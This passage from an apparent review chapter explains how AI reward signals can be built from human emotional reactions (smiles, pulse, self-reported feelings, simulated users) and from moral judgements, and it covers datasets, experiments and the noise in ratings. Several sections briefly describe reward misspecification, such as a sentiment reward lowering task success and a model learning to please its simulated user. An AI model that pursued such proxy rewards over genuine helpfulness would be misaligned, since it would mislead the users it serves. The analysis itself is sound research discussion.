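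To separate the two cases, engineers need a second signal that carries information about valence. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used smiles in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*. Five drivers each explored a simulated maze for about 11 minutes while a webcam filmed them. Software measured their smiles, and the researchers trained a network to predict the probability of a smile from the view ahead.

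Training a new policy on this reward would have taken a very large number of attempts, so they adjusted an existing policy that imitated a human driver. It gave a probability to each of five steering angles, and the researchers added the smile that the network predicted for the view in that direction:

score of an angle = policy's probability + 6 × predicted smile

The car took the steering angle with the highest score. For example, if the policy gives 50% to turning left and 40% to going straight, but the predicted smiles are 0.10 and 0.15, the scores are 1.1 and 1.3 and the car goes straight. The researchers also tested a version that used predicted pulse instead of predicted smiles.

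| Steering | Time before a crash | Area covered per attempt | Area covered per second | Crashes in 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| With predicted pulse | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| With predicted smile | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

The car with the pulse prediction crashed least but covered the least new ground per second. The car with the smile prediction covered the most ground per attempt, mainly because it drove for longer than the imitating car, though it covered slightly less per second. These results fit the idea that pulse encourages caution and smiles encourage exploration. But a difference of four crashes is small, and none of the comparisons used a network trained on shuffled smiles. If the drivers smiled more on open stretches, the network could have kept the car away from walls without learning anything about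 delight.

Predicted smiles have also influenced the sketches a program makes. McDuff and Kapoor describe work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used one group's smiles to train the program. Its sketches then prompted more positive facial expressions from other people.

### Predicting what viewers say they feel

A model can't learn much about what people enjoy from four or five drivers in one maze. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) collected reactions on a far larger scale by asking people how they felt instead of measuring their bodies or faces. Its two datasets use short silent videos, averaging about 14 seconds.

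The first, Video Cognitive Empathy, has 61,046 videos. About 13 online workers watched each one, chose the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the whole spread of answers for each video because people can react differently to the same clip.

The second, Video to Valence, has 26,670 of the same videos. Workers compared pairs of videos and said which was more pleasant. Much as in earlier work on written scenarios, the researchers trained a model to give each video a single pleasantness score, applying the Bradley-Terry model's function to the difference between two videos' scores. A score like this could serve directly as a reward.

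| Test | Best video model | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The top predicted emotion is among the viewers' top three | 68.9% | 35.7% for always answering "amusement" |
| Picks the more pleasant of two videos | 86.7% | 50% for guessing |
| Puts three or four videos in the right order | 44.6% | 17% for guessing |

The 86.7% comes from easy cases. Nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least eight agreed. A pair has about a 93% chance of passing this filter if 95% of people find one video more pleasant, but only about a 20% chance if 70% do. The training and test data therefore contained few pairs that divide people, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle them.

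A separate analysis supports using detailed emotional reports. A simple model given only the strength of viewers' joy picked the more pleasant video 51% of the time, no better than chance. It was right 89.6% of the time when given all 27 emotions. But the model needed viewers' answers as input, so it couldn't replace the viewers.

Because the labels are self-reports, these models predict explicit feedback about feelings. This avoids having to interpret a smile, but self-reports can be inaccurate, since a worker paid to watch clips may choose "awe" without feeling much. Mazeika and colleagues didn't train an agent on the predictions. They warn that their workers may not represent other cultures or any particular individual, and they discourage using the annotations in deployed systems. But they suggest that recommender systems could eventually use such predictions instead of watch time, which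 can be high for videos that make people envious or angry.

### Rewards from simulated users

A conversation, unlike a video, changes with the person's reactions, so a model that predicts reactions to an assistant has to predict the user's next message as well as their feelings. Researchers now use language models to simulate both.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, built a system called LUSTER that handles search and booking requests. At each turn it generates several possible replies. A simulated user responds to each and reports one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, neutral or abusive. The researchers convert these to +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative, then compare each reply with its alternatives:

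reward = (reply's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four replies score +1, +1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.25, so they differ from it by 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, about 0.83, gives rewards of about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The neutral reply gets a negative reward because the two +1 replies raise the average above 0.

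The same neutral reply would earn 1.73 if the other three had each scored −1, nearly twice the reward for a satisfying reply in the first set. So the reward shows only which reply was better in that situation, much like a choice between replies in RLHF. If all four replies get the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the researchers discard them, whether the simulated user was delighted or furious with all four.

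To see what the emotional reward contributed, Feng and colleagues trained several versions of LUSTER and tested each on 3,000 simulated conversations. "Sentiment" is the simulated user's average score, and "errors" are details the system left out or made up.

| Version | Task success | Sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Learned emotion labels, no reward | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
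| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

With the sentiment reward alone, the simulated users showed the most positive sentiment, but task success fell. The researchers suggest that the simulator can respond positively even to replies with incomplete or invented information. Adding the task reward reversed this drop. However, when they repeated the experiment with another language model, the same sentiment reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%.

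People recruited online also tried the system. They said it had given them all the information they needed in 90.9% of conversations, compared with 87.8% for the version without emotion training. They rated their own feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05. With fewer than 100 ratings for each version, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The version without emotion training also had no reinforcement learning, so any improvement could come from the emotional reward, the task reward or both.

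*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) relies much more heavily on a simulated user's feelings. It gives each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, a language model playing the user writes out the user's thoughts, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and answers. The reward is the final score divided by 100. If a simulated version of the woman started at 40, fell to 10 when the assistant listed possible diseases and finished at 70, the reward would be 0.70. The reward would be the same if she had never been frightened and still finished at 70, because it depends only on the final score.

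Training on 500 scenarios raised a small language model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to give replies that DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. In casual chat, which wasn't part of its training, the model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.0 in casual chat, although its 62.7 on emotional support was lower than the trained model's score.

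Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning about the user's personality and goals. In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually means that a program can check an answer against the correct one. The simulator's score can't be checked this way because there is no real person whose feelings it could be compared with. The researchers do cite evidence that the score correlates with a standard questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

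The training also moved the best model from about −4.5 to +4.1 on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). It gave much more praise and sympathy, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues present this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could make the model less helpful to someone who mainly needs to hear that she should keep her appointment.

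*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for factual reliability. The model also predicts how its reply will change the user's needs and feelings, and a second model rewards it if the prediction is plausible. On all four of the paper's sets of test conversations, EmoLLM received higher empathy scores than a model trained with RLVER. However, those conversations were also role-play, so the scores depend on one model's estimate of how a simulated person would respond.

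### Do simulated users react like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

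A simulated customer that scores every reply too high by the same amount needn't spoil a relative reward like LUSTER's, because the differences between scores stay the same. Failing to simulate frustration is more serious. If a real customer would be satisfied with two of four replies and annoyed by the others, but the simulated one is satisfied with all four, the scores are identical and the system learns nothing from them.

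The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of real users, while separate groups of people matched one another at 92.7. Stronger language models weren't reliably better simulators, so the gap may not close as models improve. The human customers were also acting out instructions, and people with their own money at stake might get even angrier.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how such gaps affect an assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Language models provided the rewards by judging the quality of the conversations, not by simulating emotions, but the simulator still determined what the assistant practised on. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing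 language model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no improvement, and using a larger role-playing model didn't help. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

Human data can also improve simulators' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports a test on 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant's help with maths or writing. In that test, simulators trained to produce ratings matched the people's scores better than simulators only instructed to act as users.

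### Hume AI's case for an emotional reward

Hume AI, a company that sells voice AI, proposes a reward model trained on recordings that many people have labelled for emotional expression. The reward model would score the audio of each conversational turn, because a transcript leaves out hesitation and strain. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* claims that instructions such as "sound empathetic" produce one generic tone, and that a model learns to adjust its tone to the situation only if training rewards this.

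Hume AI also argues for keeping this reward separate from the reward for completing the task, so that a system can't gain on one by giving up the other. The results for LUSTER support the concern, since using its sentiment reward alone reduced task success. But LUSTER and the simulated car both add their two rewards together, which still allows this trade-off. With equal weights, a reply that gains 0.3 in warmth and loses 0.2 in task success gets a higher total reward. Engineers could prevent this by requiring a minimum on each, but Hume AI doesn't explain how it would keep the rewards separate. Its post ends with an invitation to customers and reports no experiments showing that the approach works.

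Hume AI already sells the kind of software such a reward would need. Its *Expression Measurement* describes scores for up to 413 named expressions in speech and 48 in faces, and recommends the software for evaluating generated speech. The company cautions in *About the Science* that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind". A reward model trained on such scores would learn how a voice sounds to listeners. That is a reasonable target for the assistant's own voice, but weaker evidence of what a user feels.

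Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that AI evaluators agreed less with people on more subjective questions about voices, and sometimes seemed to infer the emotion from the words. If used to train an assistant, an evaluator with this fault would reward it for saying "I'm so sorry" even in a cheerful voice.

### Unfamiliar situations and individual people

Even a predictor trained on real reactions can fail when an agent does things that people didn't do. The drivers were trying to navigate the maze, so their recordings probably contain few of the views that an untrained agent sees while steering at random. The network has to extrapolate to predict how a driver would react to those views, which make up much of what the agent sees early in training. In the experiment by Zadok and colleagues, a car that steered at random crashed 230 times in 2,000 seconds.

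RLVER shows a similar problem with unfamiliar users. The model that scored 79.2 with the usual simulated users scored 59.6 with simulated users who were more reserved about their feelings and accepted fewer of its suggestions. A model trained with the reserved users scored only 44.7 with them, perhaps because they gave too little feedback for it to learn from. Many real people are reserved, and an assistant trained with talkative simulated users may be least helpful to them.

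Training also makes prediction errors worse because it searches for high scores, which favours replies that the predictor overrates. Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies that would all please the woman equally, and the predictor's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The reply with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 25 points on average.

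Even an accurate average can lead to a bad choice for an individual. Suppose a joke about hospitals pleases six patients in ten (+1) and upsets the other four (−1), while a plain reply pleases one in ten and leaves the rest neutral (0). The joke averages 0.2 and the plain reply 0.1, so an assistant trained on the average will tell everyone the joke. The scale also doesn't show how upset the four patients are. The pulse experiment has the same problem, because one driver found the maze very stressful and another found it only a little stressful, but each driver's readings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

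A model that predicts the whole spread of reactions, as Mazeika and colleagues' first dataset allows, would show that the joke divides people. Engineers could then reject any reply that the model predicts would distress more than one reader in ten, however much the others would enjoy it.

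## Moral reactions and moral judgements as training targets

The woman from the clinic first recoiled at keeping her scan from her husband for a few days, then decided it was fine. Engineers who want a system to learn right and wrong from her have to decide how much weight to give her initial reaction and how much to give her later judgement. That choice depends partly on where moral judgements come from, which psychologists have debated for decades.

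### Intuition and reasoning

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually judge an act wrong by immediate intuition and then look for reasons to support that verdict. His best-known evidence came from interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and keep it secret. Many people called this wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often gave up the reason but kept the verdict. Haidt still thinks reasoning matters between people, because one person's argument can prompt a new intuition in someone else.

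Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, even though this would also kill one person to save five. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, proposed that a fast emotional response makes people refuse to push, and that it competes with slower reasoning, which favours saving more lives. In 2001, Greene and colleagues reported that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge. If he is right, a system trained on immediate reactions would learn a strong aversion to direct physical harm, while one trained on considered verdicts would give more weight to how many people die.

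Other experiments suggest that reasoning plays a larger part in moral judgement. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants didn't believe the siblings' act was harmless, so they had a reason for condemning it. Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene (2012) found that a strong argument made people more tolerant of the siblings if they had time to think about it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an answer under time pressure and then for a considered one. Most people whose considered answer was to save more lives had already given that answer under time pressure, which is evidence against the idea that only slow reasoning favours saving the larger number. Immediate and considered verdicts therefore often agree, and the choice of training target matters most when they differ.

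### Does unrelated disgust change moral verdicts?

If feelings produce moral judgements, a feeling with an irrelevant cause should change them. Researchers have tested this by, for example, giving people a bitter drink and asking them to judge acts unrelated to it. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, and tastes and smells had the strongest effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

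Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average effect of disgust fell from 0.11 to −0.01. They also regard 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments changed other things along with disgust. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support strong claims that feelings cause moral judgements.

Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) combined 101 results and reached the opposite conclusion, with an average effect of 0.40. By the same calculation, the disgusted participant would be harsher about 61% of the time. The earlier effect disappeared after a correction for missing studies, so the larger one is convincing only if it remains after a similar correction.

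People also differ in how easily they feel disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsher moral judgement. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in how harshly people judge, and it doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that the link isn't specific to disgust, because people who are sensitive to other feelings also make more extreme judgements, including about things unrelated to morality.

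Whichever side of the dispute is right, an unrelated smell can distort a reward based on a labeller's reactions. Suppose she sits near a blocked drain while reading the assistant's replies. If Landy and Goodwin are right, her verdicts will hardly change, but her face will still show disgust, and a decoder that treats disgust as disapproval will penalise whatever reply is on the screen.

Such a decoder would rely on the reverse effect, in which wrongdoing causes disgust. Salvo and colleagues estimate the size of this effect at 0.55. At that size, someone who has just learned of a wrong would, about 65% of the time, feel more disgust than someone who hasn't, so even a perfect measurement of disgust would be a weak test of whether someone disapproves.

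### From moral verdicts to rewards

Most attempts to train AI systems on human morality avoid these problems by asking people for moral judgements. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. They intended it mainly to test language models on these subjects, but other researchers have since used it for training.

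For the commonsense part, online workers wrote short first-person scenarios in pairs, one describing something clearly wrong and the other something not clearly wrong. The researchers added longer stories from Reddit. Several other workers then labelled each example. The researchers discarded examples on which these workers disagreed, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. A model trained on the remaining examples learns that breaking into a building is wrong, but its training data includes few cases that divide people and few exceptions, such as a firefighter breaking in to save someone.

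For the well-being part, a worker wrote two scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the view of a typical American. For example, learning that you have cancer on your birthday ranks above learning it on your wedding day. Other workers repeated the ranking, and the researchers again discarded pairs with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000. A language model then learned to score scenarios for pleasantness from these comparisons, much as a reward model learns from choices between replies. But the workers were guessing how a stranger would feel about an imagined event.

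*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping team, applied these models to 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "take lantern" and earns points for solving puzzles. The games often reward bad behaviour. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral by the researchers' standards. A group of students spent six months reading the games' source code, marking morally significant actions and rating their severity from 1 to 3, with theft scoring 2, for example, and murder 3.

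The researchers used these marks to evaluate a game-playing agent. To guide its behaviour, they trained a separate language model on the commonsense verdicts in ETHICS and had it score each action the agent was considering. They then adjusted the agent's Q-value (expected future reward) for that action:

adjusted Q = Q − 10, if the immorality score is above a threshold

Below the threshold, the action's estimated value, Q, stays the same. Subtracting 10 from Q above the threshold in effect bans the action. The researchers compared this with the more usual approach of taking 0.5 off the reward after an immoral action. If stealing a lantern lets the player earn 5 points later, theft is still worthwhile after a penalty of 0.5, but not after Q falls by 10.

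In the table, "immorality" is the total severity of the agent's harmful actions in one attempt, and "completion" is the share of available points the agent earned.

| Source of moral guidance | How the agent used it | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Model of moral verdicts | Lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Model of moral verdicts | Lower Q-value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
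| Model of pleasantness | Lower Q-value | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| The students' own marks | Lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| The students' own marks | Lower Q-value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The model of moral verdicts reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points, and immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. Changing Q-values worked better than changing rewards, and the same was true with brain signals in the fNIRS experiment on a simulated robot. But a penalty on the reward comes after the action, so it can take the consequences into account, which a ban imposed through Q-values can't.

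The students' marks worked far better than the model's verdicts, so the model's mistakes explain most of the remaining harm. The model was right on only 63.4% of the harder commonsense questions in ETHICS. It also saw only the action, such as "I take lantern", and so gave the same score whether the lantern belonged to the player or to someone else. The agent also never got far into the games, and finishing one may require harm. The expert walkthroughs, which complete a whole game, had an immorality of 14.12.

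The pleasantness model reduced harm less overall than the verdict model, perhaps because it estimates how an event feels to the person in the scenario, and a successful theft can be pleasant for the thief. But it was better at preventing the most serious acts. Immorality from acts of severity 3 averaged 0.040 with the pleasantness model and 0.054 with the verdict model. Both figures are small, so they are only weak evidence that the two kinds of label help prevent different mistakes.

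In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used people's moral scores directly as the reward. They rewrote scenarios from ETHICS as 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people how moral each one was. At each step, a learning program chose one of ten available actions and received that action's average score, plus a small random error. This is a *bandit* problem, in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect what happens next. Any action with a score below 50 out of 100 counted as immoral.

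Wynn and colleagues studied how a program can learn such scores without trying too many immoral actions. A program that loses reward for stealing sweets will also avoid shoplifting, without having to try it, if it treats the two as similar. The researchers compared similarity ratings from 20 language models with people's ratings. The more a model's ratings resembled people's, the fewer immoral actions the program took and the better it did on 25 actions it had never tried. Similar results held for most of ten other ratings, including fairness and honesty, but similarity did not reliably help predict how difficult people would find new actions.

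The researchers present this as a step towards assistants that learn an individual's values, but the program learned from averages, which hide disagreement between raters. The random error, with a standard deviation of one point, is also probably far smaller than the disagreement between real people.

All of these training signals are explicit feedback. The labels in ETHICS, the marks in the games and the scores for the 50 actions record what people said about acts or scenarios, and none of them measure what people felt.

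### Training on moral brain data

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried using the brain's response to moral scenarios directly as a training target. They used an existing dataset in which people read about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each from 1 to 4 while an fMRI scanner tracked blood oxygen throughout their brains. The researchers trained language models to predict the activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of each scenario. They also trained some models on ETHICS, either at the same time or in sequence.

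The researchers hoped that the models would process moral scenarios more as people do. To check, they used scenarios they had held back to calculate a *brain score*, the correlation between real brain activity and the activity predicted from a model's internal state. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Language model | Before training | After training on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
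| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The standard deviations were about 0.1, so none of these changes is strong evidence of an effect, and other training orders did no better. The brain data also didn't consistently improve the models' accuracy on ETHICS. The scores for regions associated with moral reasoning were no better than those for visual regions, which the researchers included as a control. They conclude that the field needs more brain data on moral reasoning. The dataset was small for this purpose, so their result doesn't rule out the approach.

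Even a higher brain score would not have given engineers a reward signal for training. Someone who reads about a theft has to recognise the words, imagine the scene and work out what the thief intended, and all of this affects the scan. A model could predict that activity well without learning which part of it, if any, was disapproval.

In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 2,352 photographs to predict which of ten moral categories people would put each one in. The categories come from moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, and consist of five virtues and their opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Annotators decided the correct category for each photograph by majority vote.

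On 589 new photographs, the network chose the right category 27.4% of the time. Guessing among ten equally common categories would give 10%. A simpler model given only the objects in each picture scored 23.6%, or about 22 fewer photographs correct. The network may therefore have learned mostly which objects go with which categories. If weapons usually appear in pictures of harm, for example, the network may classify a photograph of a sword in a museum as harm.

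Lauer and colleagues also scanned the brains of 30 people while they judged 120 of the photographs. A decoder could distinguish every pair of categories better than chance from activity in the visual cortex, which processes what people see, even in people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Visual cortex activity also partly predicted the network's internal activity (an average correlation of 0.193). These preliminary results suggest that the visual cortex carries information about a scene's moral content. But pictures of care and pictures of harm also look different, so the brain activity may reflect what people saw rather than how they felt about it.

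### When people change their answers

Moral judgements are a better training target if people give the same ones when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which described the patients in more detail.

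In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave the same one more than 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while the second would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours afterwards. People departed from their own usual answer to the hard pairs 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

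Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the unusual answers. For one pair of patients, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% of the time on the easiest pairs and up to 20% on the harder ones. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 38% of the time over ten attempts.

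The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's priorities changed. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some people came to rely more on the one or two features that mattered most to them. Others used many features throughout, and the weight they gave each one varied a lot between sessions.

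These changes made people's choices harder for an AI system to predict. Networks trained on one person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that changes each time the person gives it. But in three of the four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with time after training, as they would if people's priorities were drifting.

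It is hard to tell from choices alone whether this is noise or moral learning. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some inconsistency even from people whose values never change. If one patient has a fixed advantage of 1.8 in someone's mind, the model predicts that the person will choose the other patient about 14% of the time. But people may also learn what they think by working through cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six said they weren't confident in their judgements, and some of them would have wanted more information about the patients.

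The order of the answers contains a clue that the stability score leaves out. Suppose one person chooses A, A, B, B, B over five sessions, and another chooses B, A, B, A, B. Both gave their usual answer 60% of the time, but the first may have changed her mind, while the second seems undecided. Five answers are too few to be sure, and even a clear change may have a bad cause. For example, people who relied on fewer features in later sessions might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. Each explanation implies a different training target:

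| Why the answers changed | What engineers should train on |
|---|---|
| Random wavering over a close call | All the answers, as evidence of how close the call is |
| The person thought about it and changed their mind | The latest answers |
| The person got tired and ignored some details | The earlier, more careful answers |
| The person has no settled view yet | None of the answers until they have considered more cases |

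A system that misidentifies why a person's answers changed may treat the effects of fatigue as considered judgement, or discard a real change of mind as an error. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Their participants were members of the public who made hypothetical decisions over a period of days, so doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's views might change more over several years.

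### The case for immediate reactions

People's considered verdicts change, but that doesn't show that their immediate reactions would be a more dependable training target. None of the kidney studies measured people's feelings, so nobody knows whether their reactions were more stable than their choices.

First, reactions are harder to fake than judgements. A labeller who knows an employer will read her verdicts may give the one that makes her look good, but a flinch at the sight of someone kicking a dog comes before she can consider how it looks. This advantage is smaller for facial expressions, which people can pose, and it depends on a decoder of moral disapproval, which researchers have not yet trained in the brain-signal experiments.

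The second argument is that people can reason themselves into cruelty that their feelings would have prevented. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point in 1974 with Huckleberry Finn, who believes helping his friend Jim escape from slavery is wrong because Jim is someone's property. Huck decides to turn Jim in, but his sympathy stops him. A system trained on Huck's moral judgement would learn to return escaped slaves, while one trained on his sympathy would learn to help them. Bennett contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who treated sympathy for the victims of the SS as a weakness to overcome.

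But Huck felt sympathy for someone he knew well. People generally react more strongly to those who are close to them or in front of them, which can be unfair. Suppose the woman from the clinic begs the assistant to move her scan forward, which would delay three other patients by a week. Anyone watching would feel for her, because she is frightened and the other three are only names on a list. A labeller who reads all four files can ask which patient's scan is most urgent.

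People also feel disgust at harmless things, such as unfamiliar food or two men kissing. Disgust has often accompanied prejudice, and a system that learned from it would penalise people for being different. Explicit verdicts can contain the same prejudice, but a labeller who gives one can notice her disgust and decide that it isn't a reason to call something wrong. Without her verdict, a decoder would record her disgust but not her decision to disregard it.

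Finally, feelings hardly respond to numbers. In a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people pictured a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and answered according to how that picture made them feel. Their answers were verdicts, so asking for verdicts doesn't by itself solve the problem. But each person saw only one of the numbers. Someone who saw 2,000 and 200,000 side by side would be unlikely to value them equally, and it is easy to ask for verdicts that compare options. It is less clear that anyone's pulse would rise even twice as much for the larger number.

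The objections are most serious if engineers treat the strength of a reaction as a measure of how wrong an act is. They matter less if engineers use reactions only to identify acts that deserve a closer look, since a flinch can be a correct sign of cruelty even when it doesn't indicate how many people suffer from it.

### Selecting reliable intuitions

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose keeping immediate responses only if they are moral intuitions, which they define as automatic, confident judgements that something is right or wrong. The woman's recoil wouldn't count by itself, but an instant, confident thought that hiding the scan is wrong would. They prefer intuitions to ordinary preferences because a moral question encourages people to look for an answer that others could accept, and because confident judgements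 tend to stay the same over time.

Their proposal has three steps. First, researchers collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants that the wording of a question can influence them, tell them that the issue is controversial, or ask them to consider the opposite answer. To reduce prejudice, they could show participants images that contradict a stereotype. To separate intuitions from guesses, they would also measure confidence by asking how right the answer feels or recording arousal.

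In the second step, ethicists and psychologists look for reasons that support the remaining intuitions and discuss them with other researchers. Some intuitions will still conflict. For example, one person may want self-driving technology to serve public transport, while another cares more about the freedom of owning a car. If neither view comes from bias and good reasons support both, Cecchini and colleagues call this a *reasonable intuition conflict*. The third step leaves such conflicts to public debate and politics, which may settle them differently in different countries.

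The proposal answers part of the objection about prejudice, since it doesn't accept every strong reaction. But confidence and stability are weak tests of whether a judgement is correct, because a bigot may be confident and consistent for a lifetime. Arousal is also a doubtful measure of confidence, since someone may be agitated because she is unsure. The proposal therefore has to rely mostly on its attempt to remove prejudice, which depends on a moral view that researchers already hold. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge this, giving respect for human dignity as a reason for reducing prejudice. People's intuitions therefore can't be the only source of the system's values.

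Cecchini and colleagues haven't yet trained a system on filtered intuitions. In the kidney studies, people gave their most consistent answers quickly, in cases where one patient clearly had the stronger claim, so filtering for stability should produce cleaner data. But it would probably also remove many of the close calls, where a hospital would most want advice.

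## Noise and bias in human ratings

Suppose a labeller compares the two replies to the woman from the clinic and picks B, which lists diseases, over A, which explains the second scan. He may have skimmed A or clicked the wrong button. This would be *label noise*, a random error that could as easily have favoured A. Or he may have picked B because it is longer and he, like most of his colleagues, mistakes length for thoroughness. This would be *rater bias*, an error that pushes many labels in the same direction. Or he may want to know every possibility when he is ill, in which case he has made no error but disagrees with the labellers who chose A.

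The dataset records "B preferred to A" whether the label comes from noise, bias or disagreement between raters. These affect a reward model differently, and collecting more labels reduces only noise.

### Random errors

Suppose that 80% of careful judgements favour A, and that accidents reverse 20% of all labels. A label for A can then come from a judgement for A that was recorded correctly or from a judgement for B that was reversed:

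0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but raters record the wrong choice in 20% of comparisons, A wins 68% of the comparisons in the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the errors reduce it from log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The gap shrinks by almost half, but A still scores higher. For any true preference and any error rate below 50%, errors shrink the gap without changing which response scores higher, as long as they are equally likely in both directions.

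With few labels, noise can still reverse the order by chance. If five people judge the pair, the majority picks A 94% of the time without the errors and 81% with them. With 101 people, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts, even with the errors. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model gets a similar benefit by learning from many similar pairs.

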